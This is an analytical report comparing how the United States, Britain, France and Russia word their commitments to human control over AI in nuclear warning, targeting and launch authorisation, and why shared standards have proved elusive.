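# National positions on AI in targeting, strategic assessment and nuclear authorisation, and the obstacles to shared standards

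## The three kinds of decision and the terms for human control

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift sensor data and suggest what to strike. States with nuclear weapons must now decide how far to use such software in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and transmit the order to respond. Most of them have said that a human should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but they have not agreed which actions this covers. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found broad agreement on keeping human control but no clear statement of the specific actions that must stay under it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (July 2026) still records no agreed definitions or guidelines for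 AI in nuclear operations.

Two commitments to human control over nuclear weapons differ in how much they cover. In November 2024 Joe Biden, then US president, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that this wording covers only the decision, not the use of AI in the systems around it. Two years earlier France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. This is much wider, since a radar operator and an intelligence analyst both inform a decision, but according to Su and colleagues governments have not yet fully specified which actions they mean.

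The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty, which makes nine nuclear-armed states. Much of the diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons runs through NPT meetings, so it does not easily reach those four.

### From the sensor to the crew

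*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), written by a retired US Air Force general, describes nuclear use as the end of a long process, rather than the single choice by a head of state that people often picture. Leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, or only minutes under launch on warning (firing after sensors report an attack and before it lands). The process contains three kinds of decision. Strategic assessment means judging whether an attack is under way or being prepared, by whom and with what aim, and what responses are open. Targeting means finding, identifying, ranking and choosing what to strike, and matching weapons to it. Authorisation is the decision to order the use of a weapon, made by whoever holds the legal power to do so.

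The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes the American nuclear decision chain in enough detail to follow one decision through it. Other states arrange their chains differently.

Suppose a satellite detects a plume of heat over a foreign missile field. If the signal crosses a preset threshold, software already classifies it and raises an alert automatically. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, see AI adding faster pattern recognition to separate routine activity from threats. They also describe a US rule that at least two independent sensor systems must detect the event before an alert goes out. The two should work on different physical principles, as an infrared satellite and a radar do, and staff confirm the displays by voice with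 the sensor sites. A person at this step can still refuse to accept the signal as valid. The two-sensor rule would be less useful, though, if one AI model merged both data streams before anyone had looked at them separately, because an error in the model could then look like agreement between the sensors.

The next step is to assess what the event means. Programs calculate each missile's trajectory, point of impact and time to target, and compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help tell an attack from a false alarm. AI could combine more sources, distinguish warheads from decoys and try to predict the adversary's next move. For an attack on North America, the assessment rests on sensor information and on the judgement of one officer, the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, about whether that information is valid. The president, the secretary of defense and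 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive the assessment in an emergency conference. The commander can decline to confirm an attack, but a prediction of intent is harder to reject than a radar track because no second instrument measures intent. For a state that has pledged to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack (no first use), the assessment also determines whether its own policy permits a launch.

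Targeting mostly happens long before any crisis. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, and the regional commands nominate, vet and select targets. Engineers model how each structure would respond to a nuclear blast and give it a vulnerability number. Planners then match weapons to targets, a task known as weaponeering, and fit the result to the forces available. The US Department of Defense gives the arithmetic behind an option:

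- Probability of arrival = weapon system reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability to penetrate defences
- Damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

In an invented case where all four inputs are 0.9, damage expectancy is about 0.66. If an AI model processes new intelligence on the enemy's air defences and lowers the estimated probability of penetrating them to 0.6, damage expectancy falls to about 0.44. To restore the earlier figure, a planner can assign a second weapon to the same target, which raises damage expectancy to about 0.68 if the two weapons succeed or fail independently. The option then contains twice as many warheads against that target before anyone has authorised anything.

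The target list can also change during a crisis through adaptive targeting, in which targets are re-ranked as new intelligence arrives. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend changes of priority and even prepare technical firing solutions, which targeting officers would review and approve. An officer can remove a target from the list, reject the model's revised estimate or send the whole option back. This review depends on the officer being able to see what the software changed and on what evidence.

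Then the matter reaches the president, who alone can authorise nuclear use in the United States. Staff brief the president on the chances of success and on the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications. Advisers give their views, and allies may be consulted if time allows. Command centres already use software that lays out options and their consequences under short deadlines, and a more capable system could recommend an option. The president can refuse every option presented, including the recommended one, but is unlikely to ask for an option that was dropped in a ranking two steps earlier.

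Once the president has decided, pre-programmed systems compose the authenticated message that carries the order. AI could help route it through jammed or damaged networks faster than human operators could. Crews verify the order and can refuse it if it fails the check. Two people must act together to carry it out. The check establishes that the order is genuine, but not that the attack that prompted it was real. If the weapons are used, sensors and analysts assess the damage, and their findings go back into the target list.

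Much of this machinery also serves conventional war. Saltini and colleagues cite a US government audit finding that most of the American systems support both nuclear and conventional missions, an overlap usually called entanglement. The airborne radar used to look for low-flying aircraft in a regional conflict can also report a missile launch. Software can be entangled too. Shanahan's examples are Project Maven, the Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that applies computer vision to military imagery, and the large language models that staffs use to frame problems and analyse missions. Both can affect nuclear decisions without being part of a nuclear weapons system. If a vision model labels a truck as a mobile missile launcher for a conventional strike, an analyst may copy the label into a report, and a nuclear planner may read the report without knowing that a model contributed to it. Shanahan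 argues that US leaders should require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment behind nuclear options. He seems right at least that a rule limited to dedicated nuclear systems would not cover a case like the truck.

### Where NC3 begins and ends

The dedicated systems for commanding nuclear forces are usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia Pacific* describes NC3 as a combination of people, hardware and software that lets commanders receive data and advice, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces. NC3 must ensure that the weapons always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise, and these two demands are in tension.

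The American definition is broad. The US Department of Defense assigns five functions to NC3, and Shanahan explains what each involves:

| Function | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and events of interest |
| Planning | Developing and changing plans for nuclear use |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about nuclear use |
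| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute or terminate a strike, or to destroy or disable weapons |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces |

This definition therefore includes warning and planning. American writers divide the subject in different ways. Shanahan assigns these functions to "NC2", the exercise of presidential authority, and uses "NC3" for the means of exercising it. The American architecture is large under either definition. By some estimates, it has more than 200 separate systems, over 100 of which belong to the Air Force.

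Chinese usage is reportedly narrower. According to Su and colleagues, NC3 in China refers primarily to software and applications for the technical systems of command and control. They cite a 2024 study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, so this is an outside interpretation rather than an official Chinese definition and deserves some caution. If it is even roughly correct, however, it creates a problem for any agreement that uses the term. If both governments promised to keep AI out of NC3, an American lawyer would take the promise to include the processing of early-warning data and the software that drafts strike plans, while a Chinese counterpart might take it to cover only the programs that handle commands. The two governments could then accuse each other of cheating even if each kept the promise as it understood it.

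Where the boundary of NC3 is drawn also affects whether AI has already entered it. Saltini and colleagues judged in July 2025 that integration of advanced AI was highly likely to be under way in the United States. Two months later Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. These judgements differ partly because of the evidence used. The primer by Saltini and colleagues relies on statements by General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who called AI central to modernising NC3, and on work by OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear laboratories and the agencies that oversee them. The laboratory projects are weaker evidence than Cotton's statements, because research and model testing at a weapons laboratory do not put software into a warning centre. Shanahan quotes Cotton's testimony that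 the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making" (ML is machine learning), which is difficult to reconcile with an absence of intent unless NC3 is defined fairly narrowly. He also regards indirect integration, into systems next to the nuclear ones, as all but certain, and a slightly wider definition of NC3 would include some of those systems.

None of this has to break a pledge that humans decide. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, notes that there are many ways to integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), from processing early-warning data to autonomous targeting, while keeping people in the decision-making process.

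### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful control

The terms for where those people stand come largely from a separate debate about conventional weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Governments have discussed such weapons in United Nations forums since 2014.

One example illustrates all the main terms. A program produces a list of ten targets, say air-defence radars, for a strike with conventional missiles. In the first case, an officer spends twenty minutes on the list, looks at the imagery, queries two targets and approves the other eight. In the second, the officer has twenty seconds and approves all ten. In the third, the missiles will launch at a set time unless the officer vetoes the strike.

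The first two cases have a *human in the loop*, so the system cannot act until a person approves. The Arms Control Association quotes the definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, under which such a system must "require human operator selection and authorization" before it engages specific targets. The second case may not strictly meet this definition, because the program made the selection and the officer only authorised it. The third case has a *human on the loop*, where the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. In a fully automated system, no person would approve the strike or be able to stop it.

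These terms identify where human approval comes in the process, but not its quality. An officer with a veto, the full data and half an hour to use them might well exercise more control than one who has to approve ten targets in twenty seconds. The second officer can hardly do more than trust the list, and even with more time, people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The phrase "in the loop" can also mislead. Su and colleagues report that some American specialists dislike it because it suggests that a person steers the weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is close to impossible in practice.

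*Meaningful human control* is meant to describe the quality of the control. It requires that the person have the information, time and power to make a real decision, and only the first of the three cases arguably meets this standard. A 2024 United Nations report, summarised by Su and colleagues, lists what states consider necessary for the human operator of an autonomous weapon. The list includes enough information about the system and the setting to comply with international law, and the ability to exercise judgement, to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use, to change the objectives, and to interrupt or switch off the system. These requirements are demanding, but they do not specify a minimum time for the decision. The standard is also contested. Russia rejects "meaningful" control as a basis for agreement, and the United States prefers to speak of appropriate levels of human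 judgement.

These terms are harder to apply to the nuclear chain than to the radar list because they suit actions, which a person can approve or veto. A strategic assessment is a belief about the world, and a leader who has read that an attack is ninety per cent likely cannot undo having read it. For a human to be "in the loop" when a model informs a nuclear decision, someone would have to examine the model's estimate before it reached the leader and be free to withhold or correct it.

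## The United States, Britain and France: a human in the loop as a national commitment

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised, as a matter of national policy, to keep humans in control of the actions that inform a nuclear decision. Each government is responsible for its own weapons, publishes its intentions and asks other nuclear-armed states to follow its example. None has accepted an international body's authority over its nuclear command systems, and all three voted against Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

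A year earlier, in 2021, an American advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had made a similar proposal. According to the Arms Control Association, it recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use. It also wanted the United States to discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with Russia and with China. In May 2024 Paul Dean, then a senior arms control official at the State Department, said that the United States would never leave a decision on nuclear use to AI, and he invited China and Russia to say the same.

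The governments argue that a national pledge takes effect at once and reveals no secrets. The UK Government writes in its *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) that transparency should improve understanding "without creating proliferation or national security risks". It values the P5 Process, the regular meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states, as a place for discussion but not for negotiating binding measures. France similarly argues in its own report to the members of the NPT, *Доклад, представленный Францией* (2025, Russian edition), that regular public statements of doctrine make it predictable, which strengthens stability and trust. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, where members review how it has been carried out, the US Government likewise pointed to the nuclear policies it routinely publishes.

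In its report, France says that its own unilateral disarmament entitles it to call on others to act. But it adds that disarmament commitments last only if they are reciprocal, and that a lack of reciprocity entrenches strategic imbalance. By the same reasoning, a promise on AI is secure only while rivals make and keep an equivalent one.

A government can also withdraw what it has offered voluntarily. In that report, dated March 2025, France still reported an arsenal of fewer than 300 warheads. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) reprints a speech of 2 March 2026 in which President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would increase its number of warheads and stop publishing figures. He needed no other state's consent for either change. The promise on AI has no firmer legal basis, though breaking it would probably do a government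 more political damage than ceasing to publish a number.

### The wording from 2022 to 2026

The Arms Control Association has collected the main texts, which differ more than the shared phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

| Date | Text | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
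| August 2022 | Joint working paper of the three states for the NPT review conference | "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions |
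| 2026 | French national report to the NPT review conference | Notes the joint commitment of August 2022 |
| May 2026 | US national report to the same conference | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" |

In June 2022 Britain committed to maintaining human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This leaves a lot of room for AI, because the Ministry of Defence defines the term broadly. The European Leadership Network's *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) quotes the ministry's definition of AI as a family of general-purpose technologies that may let machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence. A good deal of ordinary automation might count. "Political control" refers to the final decision. The British government explains in its draft report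 that only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use and that this "ensures that political control is always maintained". Software could therefore detect an attack, interpret it and draw up the response without breaching the commitment, provided that the prime minister gave the order.

The joint paper, two months later, covered much more of the decision process by adding the word "informing". It also called the decisions "sovereign", which suits three governments that cooperate closely but do not share the power to launch. France's strategic review of July 2025, also reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, offers European allies a dialogue on French deterrence, provided that the president alone still decides whether to use the weapons.

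The Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop". It also extended the commitment to decisions to *terminate* nuclear use, so a program could not start or end a strike on its own authority. This addition is sensible because a false message that a war is over could be nearly as dangerous as a false report that one has begun.

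Congress enacted Section 1638, so a new administration cannot drop it by rewriting a policy document. It is also the strictest of these texts on what the human must do. It calls for "positive" human actions, which somebody has to take, so an arrangement with a human only *on* the loop would not satisfy it. But this principle applies only to the *execution* of the president's decisions. The same sentence adds that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards or the validation of messages from command authorities, but neither provision covers a mistaken judgement that an attack is under way. Congress also chose the weak wording "should not compromise" and attached no penalty.

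France's 2026 report includes the 2022 commitment under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. The paragraph on political control in the March 2025 version covered the president's sole authority and the legal procedures that support it, but did not mention AI. France has now added the pledge, previously made in a joint diplomatic paper, to its own account of its doctrine, which gives the pledge a little more weight.

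Britain published its final report, the UK Government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026), on 26 February 2026. In his written statement to Parliament that day, the Foreign Office minister, Doughty (2026), listed "advances in disruptive technologies" among the developments that have increased nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. The report's March 2025 draft does not mention AI in its paragraphs on nuclear doctrine and risk reduction either. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 survey relies on the 2022 strategy, the joint paper and a 2024 summit document for Britain's position.

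### What "informing and executing" covers

"Executing" is the easier word: a person must be involved in each critical action between the leader's decision and the launch.

"Informing" is looser. It could cover only the final briefing to the president, or every step back to the planners who chose the targets years before. The joint paper and the posture review limit the promise to "critical" actions but do not list them, so a government could put an AI model into almost any part of the warning process and maintain that the step was not critical.

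Both 2022 texts cover decisions on the *employment* of nuclear weapons, which leaves out some consequential decisions. A government that disperses its bombers or sends more submarines to sea in response to an AI warning has not employed a weapon, but its adversary may still put its own forces on alert. France reserves decisions about the operational status of its nuclear forces, as well as their use, for its president, but the joint commitment on AI does not mention readiness.

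The US text of May 2026 omits the phrase "all actions critical to". The promise may be narrower without "all actions" but wider without "critical to". Suppose American software takes four steps after a satellite reports heat over a missile field: it classifies the plume, merges the infrared and radar tracks, estimates the attacker's aim and ranks the possible responses. If officials regard all four steps as critical, the 2022 sentence requires a person at each of them. The 2026 sentence requires only "a human" in a loop that could take in the whole process, so one officer who briefs the president on the finished product might be enough. If officials regard only the briefing as critical, however, the 2022 sentence leaves the four steps to the software. The 2026 sentence has no such threshold, so it arguably covers the four steps because they all inform the decision.

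So the newer text covers more steps but may require less at each one. The 2022 sentence also opened with "in all cases", so that phrase does not settle whether the requirement has weakened. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation, and most likely somebody shortened a long phrase for a diplomatic report. The omission still matters because it gives allies and critics less basis for requesting a list of the critical actions, which was an obvious request under the old wording.

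The 2022 commitment has lost some of its standing. The Trump administration does not intend to update the posture review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, so no new review will repeat or replace that commitment. The current administration's own statement is the sentence in the 2026 report, alongside section 1638, which is law.

### The clause that left the Political Declaration

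In February 2023 the United States tried to extend the commitment beyond the three states. At a summit on military AI in The Hague, it presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles for other governments to endorse. The first version contained a nuclear clause that repeated the joint paper's wording almost exactly but changed "we will" to "states should".

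The revised version of November 2023, which other governments then endorsed, has no such clause, so states that endorse it promise nothing about nuclear weapons. It covers matters such as legal review, training, testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The revised text does not explain the change. One plausible reason is that most of the endorsing states have no nuclear weapons and could hardly promise to keep humans in control of them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same formula reappeared a year later in the *Blueprint for Action*, the outcome document of a 2024 summit on responsible military AI in South Korea. Many states without nuclear weapons endorsed it, as did the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. The *Blueprint* says human control is "especially crucial" for the actions the formula covers but does not require signatories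 to run a nuclear command system, which may have made it easier to accept. Washington may also have preferred to limit its own declaration to conventional forces and raise nuclear matters with the other nuclear-weapon states. Both explanations are inferences from the texts.

### Looser rules for conventional targeting

All three governments allow machines more freedom with conventional weapons than they have pledged to allow with nuclear ones. This matters for nuclear policy too, because conventional and nuclear systems are entangled.

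The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each target. It permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most of these must pass a review by senior officials before formal development and another before the armed forces field them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The United States told a UN expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and the task.

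The directive governs only weapon systems, so a program that just recommends targets to an officer does not need the senior review, however much the officer relies on it. The secretary of defense can also rewrite the directive, because it is an internal policy. In 2023 Congress required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but it did not give itself the right to approve changes. The 2023 version of the directive was still in use in early 2026, when OpenAI published language from its Pentagon contract that cited it.

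Other Pentagon plans put pressure on that policy. In a January 2026 strategy, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for an "AI-first" force and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. One of the strategy's projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to executing strikes. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. The requirement for human judgement remains, but the officer's role shrinks as agents do more of the work before a strike, and the word "appropriate" is vague enough to allow this.

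Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence said in a policy statement accompanying its 2022 strategy that this could mean a person supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits of its operation beforehand. The government has since told the United Nations, in *United Kingdom perspectives on the opportunities and challenges*, that the armed forces and the rest of society are adopting AI at an "extraordinary pace".

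France distinguishes between fully and partly autonomous weapons. Florence Parly, then defence minister, said in 2019 that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can set or change the framework of its own mission without a person's approval, and said France should not develop one. In a partly autonomous weapon, software may identify, classify and even engage targets within limits set by a commander, who remains responsible.

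The three positions are close in practice, as a hypothetical case shows. A commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, into an area twenty kilometres across for one hour. It is programmed to strike any radar whose signal matches a stored list, and nobody approves the specific radar it strikes. The Pentagon would classify the munition as autonomous and could field it after the required reviews. Britain might accept the limits on area, time and type of target as sufficient human involvement. France would probably call the munition partly autonomous because it cannot change its own instructions. All three countries could use it, although no human would be in the loop in the sense of the American nuclear pledge.

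A reasonable argument supports the difference. A munition that attacks the wrong radar does limited harm, and a defender facing dozens of incoming missiles may have no time to approve each interception. But the harm may not stay limited if the radar belongs to an adversary's early-warning network.

### AI in American nuclear command systems

The Pentagon has published more about its plans than the British or French governments, though mostly at the level of strategy. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the armed services, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but write in their own names.

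The strategy has three pillars, called sense, make sense and act. AI is central to "make sense", where software takes in, organises and analyses information with increasing speed and autonomy so that commanders can decide faster. The fourth of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. A later version extends the network to key allies.

In the same year, the Pentagon planned to connect nuclear command to a network in which AI interprets information, and the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for whatever is critical to informing a nuclear decision. The plan and the promise are compatible if people check the AI's output before it reaches the president. How much they would have to check depends on what the integration involves. It could be as modest as a shared communications link that lets nuclear commanders see conventional data, or it could mean that one set of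 models processes warning data for both conventional and nuclear war. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment in the enlarged plan and measure its progress, which suggests that the programme was not yet well defined.

General Cotton of Strategic Command told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. Like Dean, he ruled out letting a machine decide on nuclear use, but neither man ruled out a model that estimates whether an attack is real, predicts what the adversary will do next or recommends a response.

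Changes in nuclear strategy may increase the demand for such models. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the Pentagon is planning new guidance on nuclear employment that would emphasise tactical weapons and limited options. Officials previewed it in August 2026 at Strategic Command's conference in Omaha. Planners can prepare a large strike on fixed silos and bases years ahead, but a limited strike on an armoured column or a mobile launcher depends on knowing where the target is now, how the attack would affect people nearby and how the adversary might respond. A president who wants many such options at short notice will need staff to produce them quickly, and AI is an obvious tool for that work. The Pentagon has not announced that it will use AI in this way, but the new guidance would make it harder for staff to do the work covered by the "informing" half of the American promise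 without AI.

Less is public about Britain and France than about the United States. The European Leadership Network (2025) judges that all five nuclear-weapon states are considering AI for their nuclear operations, including functions that could directly or indirectly affect decisions. It says they are doing so because their infrastructure is ageing, they hope to benefit from new technology and they fear falling behind adversaries. Ifri, a French research institute, says automation and AI are likely to disrupt nuclear command systems and the speed of decision-making. Britain's 2022 pledge does not rule out AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In December 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to lead efforts towards an international ban on such use.

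### Where the three governments are silent

None of the three countries has listed the critical actions or stated what the person involved in each must be able to do. They have not specified how long an officer should have to examine an alert, whether the officer must see the original sensor data as well as the software's conclusion, or what happens when the two disagree.

The three states present themselves as separate centres of nuclear decision-making within NATO, and Britain argues in its draft report that this complicates an adversary's calculations. But they also share information. If the United States ran an AI model on warning data and passed a mistaken result to London and Paris, all three leaders might base their sovereign decisions on the same error. The joint paper does not indicate whether a government must apply human control to an ally's assessment before relying on it.

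Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their treaty obligations, but reserves the right to review that promise if emerging technologies produce a threat comparable to chemical or biological weapons. It has not said whether an AI-enabled attack could be such a threat.

Diplomacy may fill some of these gaps. After the 2026 review conference, the French Government reported that the five nuclear-weapon states had committed to a substantive dialogue on building confidence and reducing strategic risks. France took over the chair of the P5 Process that summer. But the Arms Control Association found no active discussions in July 2026 among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the human-control principle into practice.

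Some of the silence is deliberate. Britain and France do not say exactly when they would use nuclear weapons, because they believe an adversary who is unsure of the threshold will stay further away from it. This is a reason to keep secret what would provoke a nuclear response, but less obviously who checks an alert. The American two-sensor rule is already public. The United States could also disclose whether a person must look at each sensor's data before an AI model combines them, without revealing to an adversary when the president would fire.

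## Russia: human responsibility without shared criteria

Russia agrees that people should control weapons that use AI, but it does not want other states to define what control means. It explained why in a submission under General Assembly Resolution 79/239, the December 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain. Russia wrote the submission for *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), a report in which the UN Secretary-General summarised member states' views. The submission does not mention nuclear weapons, which Russia addressed separately in its March 2026 national report to the NPT review conference.

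### The case for existing law

International humanitarian law requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain and to take precautions before they attack. Machines have no legal duties, so these fall on people. In its submission Russia places responsibility on the official who assigns a weapon its mission and orders its use. That official must understand how the weapon works and decide whether and how to use it, while developers and manufacturers answer for their own decisions. On this view, an officer who strikes a hospital cannot use the software's choice of target as a defence. Russia's position also implies that a new treaty would only repeat existing law. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the 1977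 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already provides for a legal review of new weapons.

Russia also argues that each state should choose its own means of control, which need not be direct. This is reasonable. If jamming cuts the radio link to a drone, a commander who limited its targets, area and flight time beforehand may have controlled it better than one who expected to steer it. Vorontsov's department adds that AI can make strikes more accurate than human operators can, so a badly drafted restriction could lead to more civilian deaths.

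Moscow's most persuasive argument is that nobody has settled "who determines, and by what criteria" whether a state uses AI responsibly. The Russian Federation (2026) made this objection in a position paper for UN consultations in Geneva in June. It expects a group of leading states to write standards that leave themselves free and hold back countries they consider undesirable, and it warns against discriminatory export controls. If a treaty requires "context-appropriate" control without describing the contexts, the states that dominate the discussion can approve an ally's air-defence system that lets software choose which incoming objects to shoot at, and condemn a rival's use of the same system. The American standard of "appropriate" judgement could be applied just as selectively.

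The argument from responsibility is much weaker for nuclear weapons. The law generally judges commanders on the information they had at the time, and Russia likewise says that control rests on "all information available" when someone decides to use force. If an official honestly believes a model's false warning of an attack, existing law may find little fault with the official. Even where it does, blame comes after the event. An army can investigate a bad air strike and change its procedures before the next one, but a nuclear war might leave nobody to investigate.

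### Eight means of control and the terms Russia rejects

The submission calls human control "an important constraint" and lists eight ways to exercise it:

- greater reliability and fault tolerance
- limits on the types of target
- limits on the duration, area and scale of use
- timely intervention and deactivation
- testing in real operating conditions
- allowing only people who have mastered the procedures to operate the system
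- control over production of the system and its parts
- control over their disposal

Several of these also appear in the UN's 2024 list of requirements for the operators of autonomous weapons. The radar-hunting loitering munition would probably satisfy Russia, as it would Britain and France. Russia might not count it as a lethal autonomous weapon at all. Its earlier submission under Resolution 78/241 defined one as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that operates without any involvement of the operator, and a loitering munition is arguably ordnance.

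The list leaves large gaps. Russia does not specify how many of the eight means a state must use, so a government could point to careful manufacturing and safe disposal and claim to have exercised control. The submission also requires that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" be able to intervene. If the upper-level system is a staffed command post, this amounts to a human on the loop. If it is another program, no person needs to be able to intervene. Elsewhere Russia recommends continuous monitoring by an operator who can stop the mission, which suggests the first reading, but it presents this as a way to reduce risk rather than as a minimum for every weapon.

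Russia rejects several terms that other states use. Its submission on autonomous weapons opposed "meaningful human control" and "form and degree of human involvement". Its submission under Resolution 79/239 extended this objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to the technical qualities of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Russia says these categories have no general relation to law and politicise the discussion. Yet it puts reliability first among its own means of control. The two positions are compatible if reliability is a sound engineering aim but a poor legal test, though that would weaken Russia's claim that the term politicises the discussion.

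The rejection of explainability matters more for nuclear decisions. A system is explainable if its users can find out why it produced a particular result. Russia reasonably argues that this is partly subjective, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a duty officer who has three minutes to act. But to dispute a warning of an attack, an officer has to know whether it came from one sensor or two, and what the software inferred from them. None of the eight means provides this information. Training teaches operators how the system usually behaves, but not why it issued a particular warning.

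Russia drew up the list for weapons, and much of it does not suit a warning system, which must watch for missiles continuously over a huge area. Limits on duration and area therefore make little sense, and turning the system off in a crisis would leave the leadership unable to see an attack coming. Realistic testing is also difficult. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a study for the European Leadership Network, notes that developers would have to rely on synthetic data because real cases of nuclear escalation are scarce.

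Russia's submission lists "prioritizing the use of AI technology in gathering and processing information" for military decisions among its measures for reducing risk. This preference is sensible for conventional weapons, since software that sorts reports does not fire anything. In nuclear command, it would direct AI towards warning and assessment, the steps that the United States, Britain and France tried to cover with the word "informing". Russia has not said that it would apply the preference there.

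### The national report of March 2026

*Messages from Moscow* (2026), an analyst's reading of the report, quotes Russia's short statement on nuclear weapons. It says that the president decides on their use under Russia's military doctrine and its nuclear deterrence policy, last revised in 2024. It adds that Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including strict control by the highest military and political leadership, and that technological progress does not change this. The analyst had not seen such a statement from Russia before and found it encouraging.

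The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, lists Russia among the nine states that voted against Resolution 80/23, which called on states to publish policies that affirm human control over AI in nuclear command and put that control into practice. Three months later, Russia affirmed much the same principle in its own words. This was a real step, but Russia did not explain how it applies the principle.

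The Russian word *kontrol'* can mean directing something or checking on it, which leaves some doubt about whether the leadership directs nuclear forces or inspects how others run them. *Messages from Moscow* translates the word as "control", while the Arms Control Association relies on a machine translation that uses "oversight". The newspaper Kommersant (2026), which published the Russian wording, took it to mean that people must make all key decisions about nuclear weapons. This is a fair inference, but the two sentences the newspaper quotes mention neither key decisions nor AI.

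| Kind of decision | Submission under Resolution 79/239 | Passage on human judgement in the 2026 national report |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The official who orders a weapon's use is responsible; nuclear weapons do not appear | The president decides on nuclear use |
| Strategic assessment | No safeguard specific to it; Russia favours AI for processing information that supports decisions | Not named, though "the field of nuclear weapons" could include it |
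| Targeting | Limits on targets, area, duration and scale; a responsible official plans the use | Not named, though the same phrase could include it |

Neither text contains a specific commitment on strategic assessment. The national report might cover it, because the phrase "the field of nuclear weapons" is very broad. On that reading, Russia has promised decisive human judgement at every stage from detecting an attack to launching weapons, which is more than the three Western governments promised when they limited themselves to "critical" actions. But the word "decisive" weakens the promise, because if the president makes the final choice, Russia can call human judgement decisive even when software detected the attack, interpreted it and ranked the possible responses.

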